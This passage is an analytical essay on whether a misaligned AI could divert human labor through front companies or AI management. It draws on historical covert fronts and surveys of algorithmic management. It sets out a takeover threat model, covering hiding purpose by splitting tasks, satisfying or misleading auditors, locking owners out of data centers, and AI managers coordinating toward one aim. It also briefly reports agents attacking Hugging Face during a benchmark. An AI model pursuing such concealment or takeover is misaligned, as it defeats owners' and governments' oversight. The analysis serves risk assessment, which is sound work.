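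Employees who suspect something can report it. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners studied 1,921 cases of workplace fraud for its 2024 report and found that tips had uncovered 43% of them. About half of the tips came from employees. The typical fraud had lasted a year. These cases are a fair comparison because most involved an insider using a company's resources for private ends. In an earlier study of large corporate frauds in the United States, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales credited employees with exposing 17%, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%).

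An AI could exploit a gap in whistleblower law, which mostly protects people who report a crime, a danger or a breach of the rules. An employee who says that the company is building a storage site it doesn't seem to need is reporting none of these. Large companies also abandon projects all the time, and most of their staff could not explain the point of every project under way. No one has measured how much of a company's labor could go into such projects unnoticed. For a business with paying customers and attentive owners, 0.1% to 1% seems plausible, and anything near 10% would use up the profit.

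### Five workforces with a secret

People have run large organizations for hidden purposes. In 1950 the CIA secretly bought an airline in Asia, later called Air America, and used it to support American operations in Southeast Asia. In 1970 it persuaded the industrialist Howard Hughes to pose as the owner of a deep-sea mining ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer, which the agency was building to recover a sunken Soviet submarine. Iraqi interests bought Matrix Churchill, a machine-tool maker in Coventry, England, in 1987 and used it to equip Iraqi arms factories. Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, owned computer shops, restaurants and other businesses. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had no commercial front. Its employees knew they were doing secret war work, but few knew what it was for.

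| Organization | People | Who knew the purpose | Time until exposure | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air America | About 5,000, or 8,000 to 15,000 with related companies | Many pilots, informally; share of ground staff unknown | About 20 years until the press treated it as common knowledge | Nobody in particular |
| Glomar Explorer | 170 crew; thousands on the whole project | About 40 of the crew | A little over 4 years from the start of the cover story | Burglars, police sources and reporters |
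| Matrix Churchill | Several hundred | Senior managers and some other staff | Months for British intelligence; about 3 years until arrests | Its own managers, then customs officers |
| Aum Shinrikyo | About 10,000 members in Japan, over 1,000 living communally | An inner circle; prosecutors charged nearly 200 people | About 6 years from its first known murder to the main police raids | Police |
| Manhattan Project | About 125,000 at its peak | Perhaps 1%, or somewhat more | About 3 years | The US government, though Soviet spies knew earlier |

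Sources disagree on how many people Air America employed. The CIA's *Air America, Inc* (1989), a memo for Congress, gives peaks of more than 5,000 direct employees and more than 8,000 across the whole group of air companies. The New York Times (1970) reported 4,700 and about 9,300, respectively. The Los Angeles Times' *They flew for the CIA, but not really* gives more than 15,000 for all the CIA's air companies in the mid-1960s, most of them foreign nationals. In *How the CIA Runs Secret Airline in Asia*, the company says it never had more than 11,000 employees, while Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer, replies that it hid the true number, mostly by leaving out foreign staff. Even the lowest figure is far larger than the workforce in anything Andon Labs has tried.

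### How much the staff knew

Sam Jordan answered a newspaper advertisement for pilots in 1961 and flew for Air America for 14 years. He told the Los Angeles Times that he and the other pilots knew who was paying for the flights, though no one ever formally told him. They called the CIA "the customer", food "soft rice" and arms "hard rice". But Forces News' *Air America* says most pilots may not have known. Jordan's account is first-hand, but he gave it decades later, when he and other former staff were trying to win federal pensions. Both accounts could be partly right if some pilots guessed later than others.

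The CIA had reason to be vague about who the airline's staff worked for. The Air America Association's *Air America Declassified* (2019) quotes James Harris, a former CIA lawyer, as saying that keeping the cover story would have been "virtually impossible" if all the staff had learned they worked for the government. But the airline's work did not depend on their ignorance. An employee quoted in Time's *Rice in the Sky* said that staff did not care what the customer loaded as long as the pay came, and most people who suspected the truth kept flying. They were mainly Americans who had come from the armed forces, and the hidden owner was their own government, so a workforce that began to suspect it was working for a hostile AI might be less accepting.

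Aboard the Glomar Explorer, keeping workers uninformed was a more deliberate part of the plan. Time's *The Great Submarine Snatch* estimates that the 40 members of the mining staff knew the ship's purpose and that the other 130 crew probably did not. It reports that engineers on board resented taking direction from the mining technicians instead of the captain, and in 1973 the dispute went to court. *Project Azorian* (Aid, Burr and Blanton, 2010) recounts that a strike by a marine engineers' union later that year nearly made the project miss its chance to sail. The weather allowed the recovery only during ten weeks each summer, so a longer delay could have set the project back a year. The strike was not about the secret, but a front that employs ordinary workers also has to deal with their labor disputes.

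An employee could also endanger the secret by doing the cover job well. John Hollett's task was to find clients for the mining technology, so he approached the US Navy and came close to the real project. His boss reprimanded him, and the CIA had to let him in on the secret, as Michigan Engineering (2020) recounts. Although Hollett had done nothing suspicious, the agency first sent people posing as Hughes representatives to ask his friends and neighbors about his drinking, drug use and marriage. An AI that hired a good salesperson for a front company could run into the same problem and would have to either explain itself or give an order that made no commercial sense.

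The Manhattan Project divided knowledge more strictly. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, young women sat at control panels and kept the needles in range without learning what the machines were producing. In August 1945, *Life* magazine guessed that a few dozen people had understood the whole project and perhaps a thousand others had known it involved atoms, which would be under 1% of the peak workforce. That guess is probably too low, because scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory discussed the work quite freely among themselves. Even so, the great majority of the project's roughly 125,000 workers did their jobs without knowing what the project was for.

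### Who noticed, and what happened next

Outsiders noticed suspicious details at both CIA companies. Time reports that some of the Glomar Explorer's suppliers doubted its stated purpose because they were asked for giant grappling hooks and cryptographic equipment, which no mining ship should have needed. When fire officials insisted on inspecting the barge that went with the ship, they found its interior covered in tarpaulins. None of this exposed the project. In June 1974, thieves broke into a Hughes office and took secret documents, including one that linked Hughes, the CIA and the ship. According to the CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN*, the agency was so anxious to recover that document that it brought in the FBI, which enlisted the Los Angeles police, and the search attracted attention. The *Los Angeles Times* printed the story in February 1975.

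No employee seems to have started the exposure. A former crew member did talk to reporters, but Time's *The Glomar Mystery*, which appeared 21 months after the story broke, says that his interview had run only two weeks earlier. A front only has to last until its job is done, and this one lasted long enough for the ship to raise part of the submarine in August 1974. The exposure in February 1975 stopped a second voyage to fetch the rest.

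Air America's secret came out gradually. In 1970 The New York Times described the airline as "widely considered" to be a servant of the CIA, yet it kept flying in Southeast Asia for another five years. The paper said its civilian status was still useful, for example because an international agreement barred foreign military aircraft from Laos but did not mention civilian planes. It is unclear why the airline was closed. The Los Angeles Times attributes the decision to growing scrutiny from Congress and the press. Lawrence Houston, the CIA's former general counsel, told Senate investigators that there was no longer much work for the larger aircraft.

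Both projects had the protection of a government that could call off its own inspectors, which an AI would lack. The Senate's 1976 report, attached to the CIA memo, gives several examples. When the tax service announced an audit of Air America in the mid-1950s, the CIA arranged with the tax commissioner for the auditors to start work without knowing who owned the company, as a test of the company's cover. One auditor later said he had known "there was something there" but had decided it was Rockefeller money. When the head of Northwest Orient Airlines complained that Air America was taking his passengers, the CIA explained itself to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which took the CIA's side. In the early 1960s, when the airline was making a profit of more than 40% on maintenance for the Air Force, the CIA obtained an exemption from a federal review of contract profits because the reviewers might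 have worked out who owned the airline.

That last protection did not hold. In a 1974 letter, the CIA complained that the board in charge of such reviews was pressing ahead with its review of $14.4 million of Air America's profits from 1967 to 1973, and that the process would take up a lot of staff time. The Manhattan Project faced similar scrutiny from Senator Harry Truman, whose committee was investigating waste in war spending. The Secretary of War asked him to leave certain plants alone, and he did. An AI running a front company could not appeal to officials in this way, so it would have to satisfy the auditor or hope that the auditor drew the wrong conclusion.

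Insiders at Matrix Churchill and Aum Shinrikyo did warn the authorities, but a warning's usefulness depends on who receives it, and these had little effect. A Matrix Churchill employee wrote to Britain's foreign secretary in 1988 that the company was supplying machines for munitions. Two of its managers, Mark Gutteridge and Paul Henderson, were already in contact with British intelligence or soon would be, and the government let the exports continue. Henderson was still put on trial, and the case collapsed in 1992 when it emerged in court how much officials had known. In Japan, a former Aum member anonymously told police in 1990 where to find the body of one of the sect's victims, but they searched and found nothing.

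Aum is also the closest of the five to a front staffed by people who share its aims. Its members worked for little or no pay. In 2000, five years after the subway attack, Japanese police found that software companies linked to the sect had worked for more than 80 firms and about ten government agencies, often as subcontractors. The customers had not known about the link. But the sect grew by recruiting believers one by one over a decade, not by hiring, and even among these believers, its leaders shared their criminal plans with only a few.

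### Cover takes work too

A hidden owner has to keep the visible business running because it is the disguise. A CIA paper on the agency's companies says they had to follow, as far as possible, the normal practices of the businesses they appeared to be. At first Air America carried almost nothing but CIA cargo, which did not look like an airline, so it applied for passenger routes. A CIA history says it behaved "in every way" like a private airline while also supplying planes and crews for secret operations. The agency subsidized the company by up to about $1.2 million a year during the 1950s, and by 1960 the international passenger business was losing money.

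The large jets show how small a share of the work can be diverted to a hidden purpose. The CIA bought Boeing 727s for use in emergencies and kept them busy with ordinary military transport contracts. Houston could remember the CIA calling a plane off a contract for a secret operation only once, and that operation never took place. The crews spent almost all their working hours on the contracts, while the CIA gained the ability to have a jet ready within twelve hours.

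Measuring usable labor in hours misses the value of having workers available at a critical time. An AI that controlled a trucking company might gain little from its drivers in a normal year but a great deal in one particular week. If every employee worked for the AI during that week, the diverted share of labor over ten years would be only about 0.2%, but everybody would notice the diversion.

### The fronts nobody found

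All five organizations are in the table because the truth about them came out, so the table probably overstates the likelihood of exposure and understates how long it takes. A front that closed quietly after twenty years would not be included. Records are incomplete even for the famous cases. Bennett (2024) notes in *The Glomar Explorer Program and Public Release* that the CIA still withholds most of its 128,000 files on that program.

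Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only about a third of corporate fraud is normally detected. They based this on the extra fraud that came to light after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 and its former clients had to find new auditors, who examined them unusually closely. Many of these frauds were misstatements that a few executives could hide in a spreadsheet, so the figure may not apply to projects involving hundreds of workers. But it is a reason to think the table may leave out attempts that were never detected.

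The cases are also unusual because states or wealthy organizations ran them, and four of the five had a government's active help or tolerance for years. Small fronts that failed in their first month would not be in the table either.

### Three kinds of task

How much labor an AI could divert also depends on what it asks people to do. Some tasks are harmless in themselves, such as repairing a roof, keeping accounts or flying rice to a village. Others seem harmless in isolation, but a worker who saw how they fitted together would object. A third kind is plainly wrong, such as forging a safety certificate or threatening a witness. Splitting up the work so that each person sees only a small part affects these three kinds of task differently.

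Splitting up tasks that are harmless in themselves is mostly a waste. People don't need to be kept ignorant to repair a roof, and they often work worse when they are. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that young technicians at Los Alamos, who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant, solved three problems in nine months. After Robert Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months. Some of that improvement came from a better way of running several problems at once, but Feynman said the technicians devised much of that method themselves once they understood the work.

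Splitting up work hides its purpose best when each part looks harmless on its own but the whole does not. For example, engineers can have good reasons to make a car detect that it is on a test bench, since only two of its wheels turn there and the stability control might otherwise react. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars used such detection to cut their emissions during official tests. Nearly all of the company's roughly 600,000 employees could build, ship and sell those cars without learning about the software. Outside researchers tested the cars on ordinary roads and found that they emitted more than in the official tests.

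The parts still have to be combined, and in a human organization this takes planners who understand the whole project and could reveal it. An AI could do that planning itself, so the share of workers who knew the purpose might fall well below the Manhattan Project's roughly 1%. This is probably the AI's biggest advantage over earlier secret employers. It does not help with people who learn the purpose from the work itself. The Glomar Explorer's mining crew operated the claw and saw a submarine in it. Someone also has to test the finished product and find out why it doesn't work, which is hard without knowing what it is supposed to do. An unusual order can also reveal the secret by itself, as happened with the ship's suppliers.

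Splitting up a task helps least when the task is plainly wrong. A manager can divide the paperwork for a false certificate among ten people, but one of them still has to sign it. An AI would need someone who was willing, frightened or well paid, and each person it approached could go to the police instead. Aum could ask such things of some members after years of indoctrination, but an ordinary employer can't assume that any of its staff would agree.

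In the company of 100,000, harmless tasks could take up as much time as customer work and budgets allow, perhaps the equivalent of 1,000 full-time workers. Tasks that look harmless only in isolation might occupy a department of about a hundred people. The AI might find a handful of people to do plainly wrong tasks. These numbers are guesses, but their order from largest to smallest is probably right.

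### When the ordinary product is what the AI wants

The AI may want the same things the company already produces, contrary to what this section has assumed so far. An AI that planned to outgrow human control would need computing power, electricity, factories and machines that can do physical work. Companies already build data centers, power plants and robots for paying customers. If the AI ran one of those companies, the entire workforce could serve its hidden purpose by doing their ordinary jobs, without any labor being diverted. An auditor would find a well-run business with satisfied customers and a balanced budget, and an employee who wanted to blow the whistle would have nothing to report.

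This argument is much better than the claim that a company's staff will do whatever the AI asks, and it has historical support. The CIA's *Air America: Upholding the Airmen's Bond* says that in 1970 Air America landed or dropped 46 million pounds of food in Laos, mainly rice. The CIA wanted people there to have the rice because they were fighting on its side and could not farm at the same time. A pilot who believed he was flying food to hungry people was right, and he was also doing what the airline's hidden owner needed. Similarly, the shipyard workers who built the *Glomar Explorer* gave the CIA the ship it wanted, whatever they thought it was for.

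But the CIA owned the airline and the ship. When local rules required Air America to look Chinese-owned, Chinese businessmen nominally held 60% of it, but they signed deeds of trust that gave their shares to the CIA. An AI has no such deeds. Even if it designs, staffs and runs a data center perfectly, the data center still belongs to the shareholders, who can replace the AI. The state can also tax, inspect or seize the data center. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Britain froze Iraqi assets, and the Iraqi owners of Matrix Churchill could no longer use the company as they pleased, although its factory and workforce were still there.

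The 100,000 worker-years are therefore usable only if the AI can later take control of what they produced. A rough adjustment is to multiply them by the chance that it succeeds. A 10% chance gives an average of 10,000 usable worker-years, ten times what diverting 1% of the labor would supply. Even a 1% chance gives the same amount as diverting 1%. This average leaves out that the AI would end up with either everything or nothing, and that a failed attempt would warn every other owner. But the calculation shows why a low diverted share is not much comfort to someone who expects AI systems to run the companies that build data centers and robots. In that case, protection depends on the ability of owners and governments to keep control of what the staff have built, which a limit on labor does not provide.

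Taking control might require very little labor. If the AI already operated the doors, the power supply and the machines, it could perhaps lock the owners out without asking anyone to do anything wrong. Keeping control would take more labor, because a data center needs technicians to replace failed parts and a power plant needs operators on every shift. Until the takeover, these workers would have been doing ordinary work for an ordinary employer. Afterwards they would know whom they were working for, and the police or the army might be at the gate. Some would leave. Others might stay for the pay, out of fear, or because a hospital depended on the electricity. Unless the AI had robots that could replace them, it would again need people to work for it, and those people would know its purpose.

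## How much human work do software and AI already direct?

An AI would have less need to recruit people if employers had already put it in charge of them. Published figures on algorithmic management (software that assigns, monitors or evaluates work) range from the 2% of European workers who are under every main kind of software control to the 90% of American managers whose firms have at least one such tool. This makes it hard to tell from the figures how far employers have gone.

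### Four degrees of direction

In the weakest form of direction, software schedules or monitors workers by applying rules that managers set. For example, a program might assign 200 warehouse workers to shifts based on expected orders, while electronic cards record when they arrive.

Some software assesses people and makes recommendations but leaves the decision to a manager. It might rank job applicants or suggest whom to lay off. Meta employees complained that the company's AI tools had disproportionately picked people who took medical leave, according to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*.

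An AI manager does most of a supervisor's job even when a human approves its decisions. At Andon Market, Luna chose the staff and recommended a dismissal, though people at Andon Labs could have overruled it.

An AI manager that acts alone makes such decisions and carries them out with nobody checking. Luna did this for everyday matters such as leave, but people approved its decision the one time it dismissed someone. That was apparently the first dismissal by an AI boss, so an AI agent may never have dismissed anyone on its own. Agents that post errands on RentAHuman also assign work on their own, though only one task at a time.

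Much simpler software than Luna has come closer to dismissing people by itself. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had used automated decisions to deactivate drivers for suspected fraud, and that human involvement in those decisions was little more than symbolic. Uber's fraud software was far narrower than Luna, since it could not interview applicants or plan a new kind of work, but people checked it less. A survey would have to measure separately how much a system does and how closely people check it, but most measure only the first.

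### What managers report

The 90% figure comes from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, which surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. It first published the results in February 2025, in OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). Managers said whether their firm had software for any of 15 uses. Four of these involve instructing workers, for example by allocating shifts or tasks. Seven involve monitoring, from working hours to fatigue, and four involve evaluation, such as setting targets or penalizing poor performance. The table gives the main results from a later summary, OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*

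| Managers whose firms have | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 15 tools | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| A tool that instructs workers | About 90% | 69% | 25% |
| A tool that monitors workers | About 90% | 67% | 32% |
| A tool that evaluates workers | About 90% | 35% | 11% |

The countries also differ in how many tools each firm has. The OECD found that about 76% of American managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools, while European firms most often had three to five and most Japanese adopters had only one. Very few American managers reported fewer than eight. Their employers may buy large software packages that cover many uses, or some managers may have said yes to every feature of a package they barely use.

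The definition includes software that only collects data about workers, so an electronic time clock could count. The OECD attributes the high totals to this broad definition and notes that the tools need not use AI. Firms were more cautious where the consequences for workers were serious. Across the countries surveyed, 23% of firms had tools to reward good performance and 14% had tools to penalize poor performance.

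Among managers who used the tools, 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said they could not follow the software's logic. Managers who can't follow the logic behind a recommendation will find it hard to judge when to overrule it.

### What workers report

The European Commission's research arm asked workers similar questions in its AIM-WORK survey. It reached 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries in 2024 and 2025, according to *The Algorithmic Workplace*, a Social Europe article by researchers who worked on the survey. The sample represents each country's working-age population.

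*Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (Joint Research Centre, 2025) reports that software sets the shifts of 24% of EU workers and allocates tasks to 21%. It doesn't give the overlap between these groups, so software directs somewhere between 24% and 45% of workers in at least one of these two ways. Monitoring is more common: 37% have their hours recorded automatically, 36% use cards that log their entry, exit or movement, and 14% work under cameras that monitor what they do.

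The two percentages describe different amounts of control. A program may set a nurse's roster but leave her to decide what to do throughout the shift, while a handheld device may give a warehouse picker every task. Task allocation is therefore a better measure of how much labor software directs. Its prevalence varies between countries, reaching 40% of workers in Poland. Suarez-Vergne, Hemmert and colleagues (2026) have since published profiles of all 27 countries, which differ widely.

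The researchers also sorted workers by how much of this software they work under. About 7% have their physical location monitored and their work directed by algorithms, which is typical of industrial jobs. Another 9% have their computer activity monitored and their work evaluated by algorithms, which is typical of office jobs. Only 2% are under all the main types of monitoring and algorithmic management.

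A further category, "partial platformisation", is harder to interpret. According to the brief, it covers 42% of workers, each under at least one form of monitoring and one form of algorithmic management. Adding the three smaller groups would put 60% of workers under some algorithmic management. That total seems too high, because the two most common forms reach at most 45% of workers between them and the brief describes the others as much less frequent. Some people in the category may be under monitoring alone, so the figures for shifts and tasks are safer to use.

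An earlier survey of Germany and Spain found shares of 10–20%, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work*. That survey covered only two countries, so the difference does not show how fast the practice is growing. Workers can also misjudge what directs them. If a supervisor pins up a roster that a program wrote, staff may think the supervisor wrote it.

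Control is much tighter for people who work through online platforms. WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026) reports a survey by two EU agencies in which three-quarters of online platform workers said the platform constantly tracked their time. Two-thirds said it monitored their communications, and half said it watched their screens.

### Why figures on "using AI" measure something else

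The share of firms or workers that use AI doesn't show how much work AI directs, though news reports often cite it as if it did. AIM-WORK found that 30% of EU workers use AI in their jobs, but the most common uses were writing and translation. Someone who asks a chatbot to translate an email is the one giving instructions. Planning and scheduling made up a smaller share of uses, and much of that may be people organizing their own week.

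Figures on firms have a different problem, because the share of firms that use software can differ widely from the share of workers it directs. Suppose nine out of ten firms use scheduling software, but each uses it for only a tenth of its staff. If the firms are the same size, adoption is 90% but only 9% of workers have automatic schedules. Adoption can also understate the share of workers, because large firms may adopt first. If the 10% of firms that use the software employ half of all workers and schedule all of them with it, the share of workers is 50%.

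The two European surveys suggest that the first error is larger. In the four European countries the OECD surveyed, 69% of managers said their firms had software for instructing workers. Across the EU, at most 45% of workers said software set their shifts or tasks, and the figure is probably nearer 30%, because software probably sets both for many people. The comparison is rough because the surveys cover different countries and ask different questions.

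### AI agents as colleagues and advisers

Both surveys mostly predate AI agents that can do a supervisor's job. The best 2026 evidence comes from a survey of more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals by the consultancy Boston Consulting Group. *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that nearly a third of managers in the United States, Canada and the EU presented AI as a teammate or employee, and more than 20% listed AI agents on organization charts. It is unclear whether the 20% refers to all managers or only to those who presented AI as a teammate or employee, in which case the share of all managers would be about 7%.

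Neither figure shows that anyone reports to an AI. An agent on an organization chart can be one that drafts invoices and reports to the head of finance, and the BCG study describes agents as colleagues whose work people check.

BCG's experiment is more useful because it tested that checking. Participants all reviewed the same document, which contained several errors. BCG told some of them that a person had written it, others that an AI tool had, and others that a named AI "employee" had. The last group found fewer errors, took less responsibility for mistakes and were more likely to ask somebody else to review the work. People might read a proposal to dismiss a colleague more carefully than they read this document, but the result is a reason to doubt that human approval always works as a check. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) also warns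 that reliance on agents can erode people's ability to oversee them, though it bases this largely on risk scenarios that a language model wrote.

A poll by the career website ResumeBuilder found that about 60% of managers use AI for decisions about the people who report to them, according to *Your manager might be asking AI whether or not they should fire* (Gilman, 2025). Of those managers, 64% use it for decisions about terminations, or about 38% of all managers. Engadget, citing the trade site HR Dive, reports that one in four managers use AI "often or all the time" to help decide whom to cut.

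These polls are weak evidence. ResumeBuilder sells job-hunting services and benefits from the publicity, and the press account gives neither the poll's sample nor its exact questions. A manager might answer yes whether they asked a chatbot to polish a dismissal letter or asked it which of two people to dismiss. EPRS (2025), a study from the European Parliament's research service, supports the more modest conclusion that most algorithmic management in Europe assists managers and does not fully automate their decisions.

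### Europe's rules for platforms

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, which organize paid work through apps or websites. It bans firing by algorithm, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), and requires platforms to explain how their automated systems monitor and evaluate people. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* reports that workers can also contest significant decisions and ask for a human to review them.

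The directive also creates a presumption that people are employees if a platform directs and controls their work. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that automated monitoring and decision-making count toward that judgment, whatever the contract says. A platform that manages people closely through an app therefore risks having to treat them as employees.

The directive applies to platform work done in the EU wherever the company is based, according to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*. It could therefore reach an American errand site that uses automated systems to monitor or make decisions about workers in Portugal. But it does not cover an ordinary supermarket or factory that schedules its own employees by software, and such employers account for most of the workers in the Commission's survey.

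EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Together they have about 15% of the EU's population, most of it in Italy. Around ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had already met parts of the directive. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted eight countries, including Germany, that had not published a draft. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that most members had not reported any national measures, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026).

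The delay matters because a worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until it becomes part of national law. The Commission can take late governments to court, which may lead to fines. Meanwhile, the EU's general data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, with some exceptions. The drivers in the Amsterdam case relied on that law.

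### California's law on dismissal

California's governor signed the No Robo Bosses Act, Senate Bill 947, on September 30, 2026. The law, whose enacted text is reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), takes effect on July 1, 2027. It covers any automated system whose scores, classifications or recommendations assist or replace human judgment and materially affect people.

An employer may not rely *solely* on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies *primarily* on one, it must have a human corroborate the decision using the system's data or other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it. If the employer does dismiss the employee, it must give them written notice that the system was the primary basis for the decision.

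The law does not define "primarily", so courts will probably have to, according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*. Once someone has shown that an employer used an automated system, the burden of proof is on the employer. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so 100 unlawful dismissals with one violation each would cost $50,000, although a court can also award punitive damages and legal fees. The labor commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators dropped a clause that would have let workers sue for damages themselves.

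California's new law does not cover most of management. In 2025 the governor vetoed a broader bill that also covered hiring, promotion, job assignments and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* notes that the new act leaves out gig workers. The act also exempts some defense and aircraft work, and unions can waive it in a collective agreement that offers other protection from algorithmic management.

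At Andon Market, the act would let Luna keep hiring people, setting their shifts and assigning their tasks without asking anyone. Luna's one dismissal would probably have complied if the employee also got the written notice, because people reviewed the record first. The act sets no minimum time for a review, so a reviewer with 50 recommended dismissals to check in an afternoon might be less thorough.

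### What share of workers each degree covers

The estimates below overlap, because the same program may schedule a person and score their performance.

| Degree of direction | Plausible share of workers | Best available figure |
|---|---|---|
| Software schedules or monitors | 24% to 45% in the EU for shifts or tasks; at least 37% for monitoring | AIM-WORK, a large survey of workers |
| Software recommends decisions about them | Perhaps 10% to 30% in the EU | 11% under both activity monitoring and algorithmic evaluation |
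| AI manager with human approval | Probably well under 1% | A few known businesses, such as Andon Market |
| AI manager acting alone | Close to zero, apart from single errands | 72 of 779 RentAHuman offers labeled as posted by an AI |

The EU has roughly 200 million workers, so 24% is about 48 million. The American share is probably higher, since firms there report using more tools, but the OECD surveyed managers, not their staff. The range for software that recommends is a guess. Its low end is the sum of the 9% and 2% groups in AIM-WORK, and its high end allows for managers who consult a chatbot without telling anyone.

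None of the surveys described here included a question about reporting to an AI agent, so the estimate of well under 1% is based on the assumption that people would have noticed if many workers did. In the United States, 1% of workers is about 1.6 million people, roughly Walmart's workforce there. But a large company could let an agent assign tasks to a few hundred people without announcing it, so the true number may be well above the handful in the news.

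The Commission's estimate of 43 million platform workers in the EU is an upper limit on how many people there get their work from an app. It began as a forecast in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the directive, and many of those people work only part-time. Nobody has published a count of how many of them a program could suspend without a human decision. Neither the OECD survey nor AIM-WORK covers China or India, which together have more than a third of the world's workers. The surveys also don't measure how often managers reject the software's recommendations, so we can only guess when software advises a manager and when it in effect decides.

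## Would AI management across the economy make labor limits irrelevant?

Hardly anyone works for an AI manager today. If a large part of the world's workforce did, an AI with its own aims would not need to hire gig workers or start a company, because the workers it needed would already be following its instructions. We could then conclude little about what the AI could do from a limit on how much labor it could recruit.

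This argument depends on four premises:

1. AI managers direct much of the workforce.
2. Many of these managers act toward one end, although they work for different employers.
3. Their authority carries over to purposes that the employers never approved.
4. People cannot withdraw that authority in time.

### An illustration with 360 million workers

Roughly 3.6 billion people worldwide are employed or self-employed. If AI managers directed 10% of them, they would direct 360 million people. That would be about a fifth of everyone who has an employer, since only about half of all workers are employees. If the AI managers diverted 0.1% of this labor to their own purpose, the low end of what seemed plausible for an ordinary business, they could get 360,000 worker-years each year. That is about a thousand times the 350 worker-years that a very well-hidden gig operation might buy over its whole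 life, and nearly three times the peak workforce of the Manhattan Project.

But this labor would be thinly spread, because 0.1% is only two hours a year from each worker. If the 360 million people work in businesses with an average of 100 staff, each of the 3.6 million businesses would contribute 200 hours a year, or five weeks of one person's time. A bakery's staff couldn't use their 200 hours to assemble a power station on another continent. To make anything large, the AI managers would have to concentrate the diverted work in suitable businesses, or split the project into pieces and move the results between businesses. Splitting the project would create many of the same difficulties as hiring gig workers, although the managers would already know the workers and could check their work.

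Spreading the work also gives more people a chance to notice it. If each business independently had a one-in-a-million chance per year of exposing the whole operation, the chance that none of the 3.6 million would expose it within a year would be under 3%. Concentrating the same labor at 360 sites with 1,000 people each would leave fewer places to discover, but each site would be a large project that someone had to pay for.

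The total depends most on how many of the AI managers act together. The market shares in this table are invented.

| Which AI managers act together | Workers they direct | Usable worker-years per year at a diverted share of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 360 million | 360,000 |
| Those built on one developer's models, with 30% of the market | 108 million | 108,000 |
| Those sold as one product, with 1% of the market | 3.6 million | 3,600 |
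| Those at one company with 100,000 staff | 100,000 | 100 |

### How far could AI management spread?

Reaching 10% of the world's workers would be a large change from today. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of work with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan divides the arrival of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor regard most recent advances in generative AI as invention and think diffusion is still a distant goal.

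AI managers would have to go through the same stages. Developers would have to turn a model that can plan a week's shifts into a product that can run a shop, and thousands of employers would then have to trust it. Andon Market lost money and its AI manager didn't notice when staff arrived late, which suggests that the product is not ready.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with past technologies. Binder argues that slow diffusion can only delay the transformation of the economy, and points out that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. That comparison is weaker evidence about how quickly AI managers would spread, because most people who use generative AI give it instructions rather than take instructions from it.

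Management software has an advantage over robots because it needs little new equipment. Davidson and Hadshar think employers could in principle start using AI to direct manual workers quite quickly, depending on regulation and how readily people adapt. Competition could also speed adoption. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind firms that let AI make decisions. That pressure begins only when AI makes better decisions than the managers it replaces. Once it does, it seems possible that AI would manage 10% of the world's workers within some years, mostly at large employers in richer countries, since people such as farmers who work their own land have no manager to replace.

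### Would the managers act toward one end?

If two supermarket chains use AI managers, each chain wants its system to win customers from the other. Systems that serve their owners will therefore compete. AI management across the economy would make labor limits irrelevant only if systems with different owners, and often from different developers, shared an aim that none of the owners gave them. Karnofsky's 2022 essay assumed such coordination from the start.

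The most striking evidence that separate agents can work together comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Cotra, her colleague Hjalmar Wijk, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

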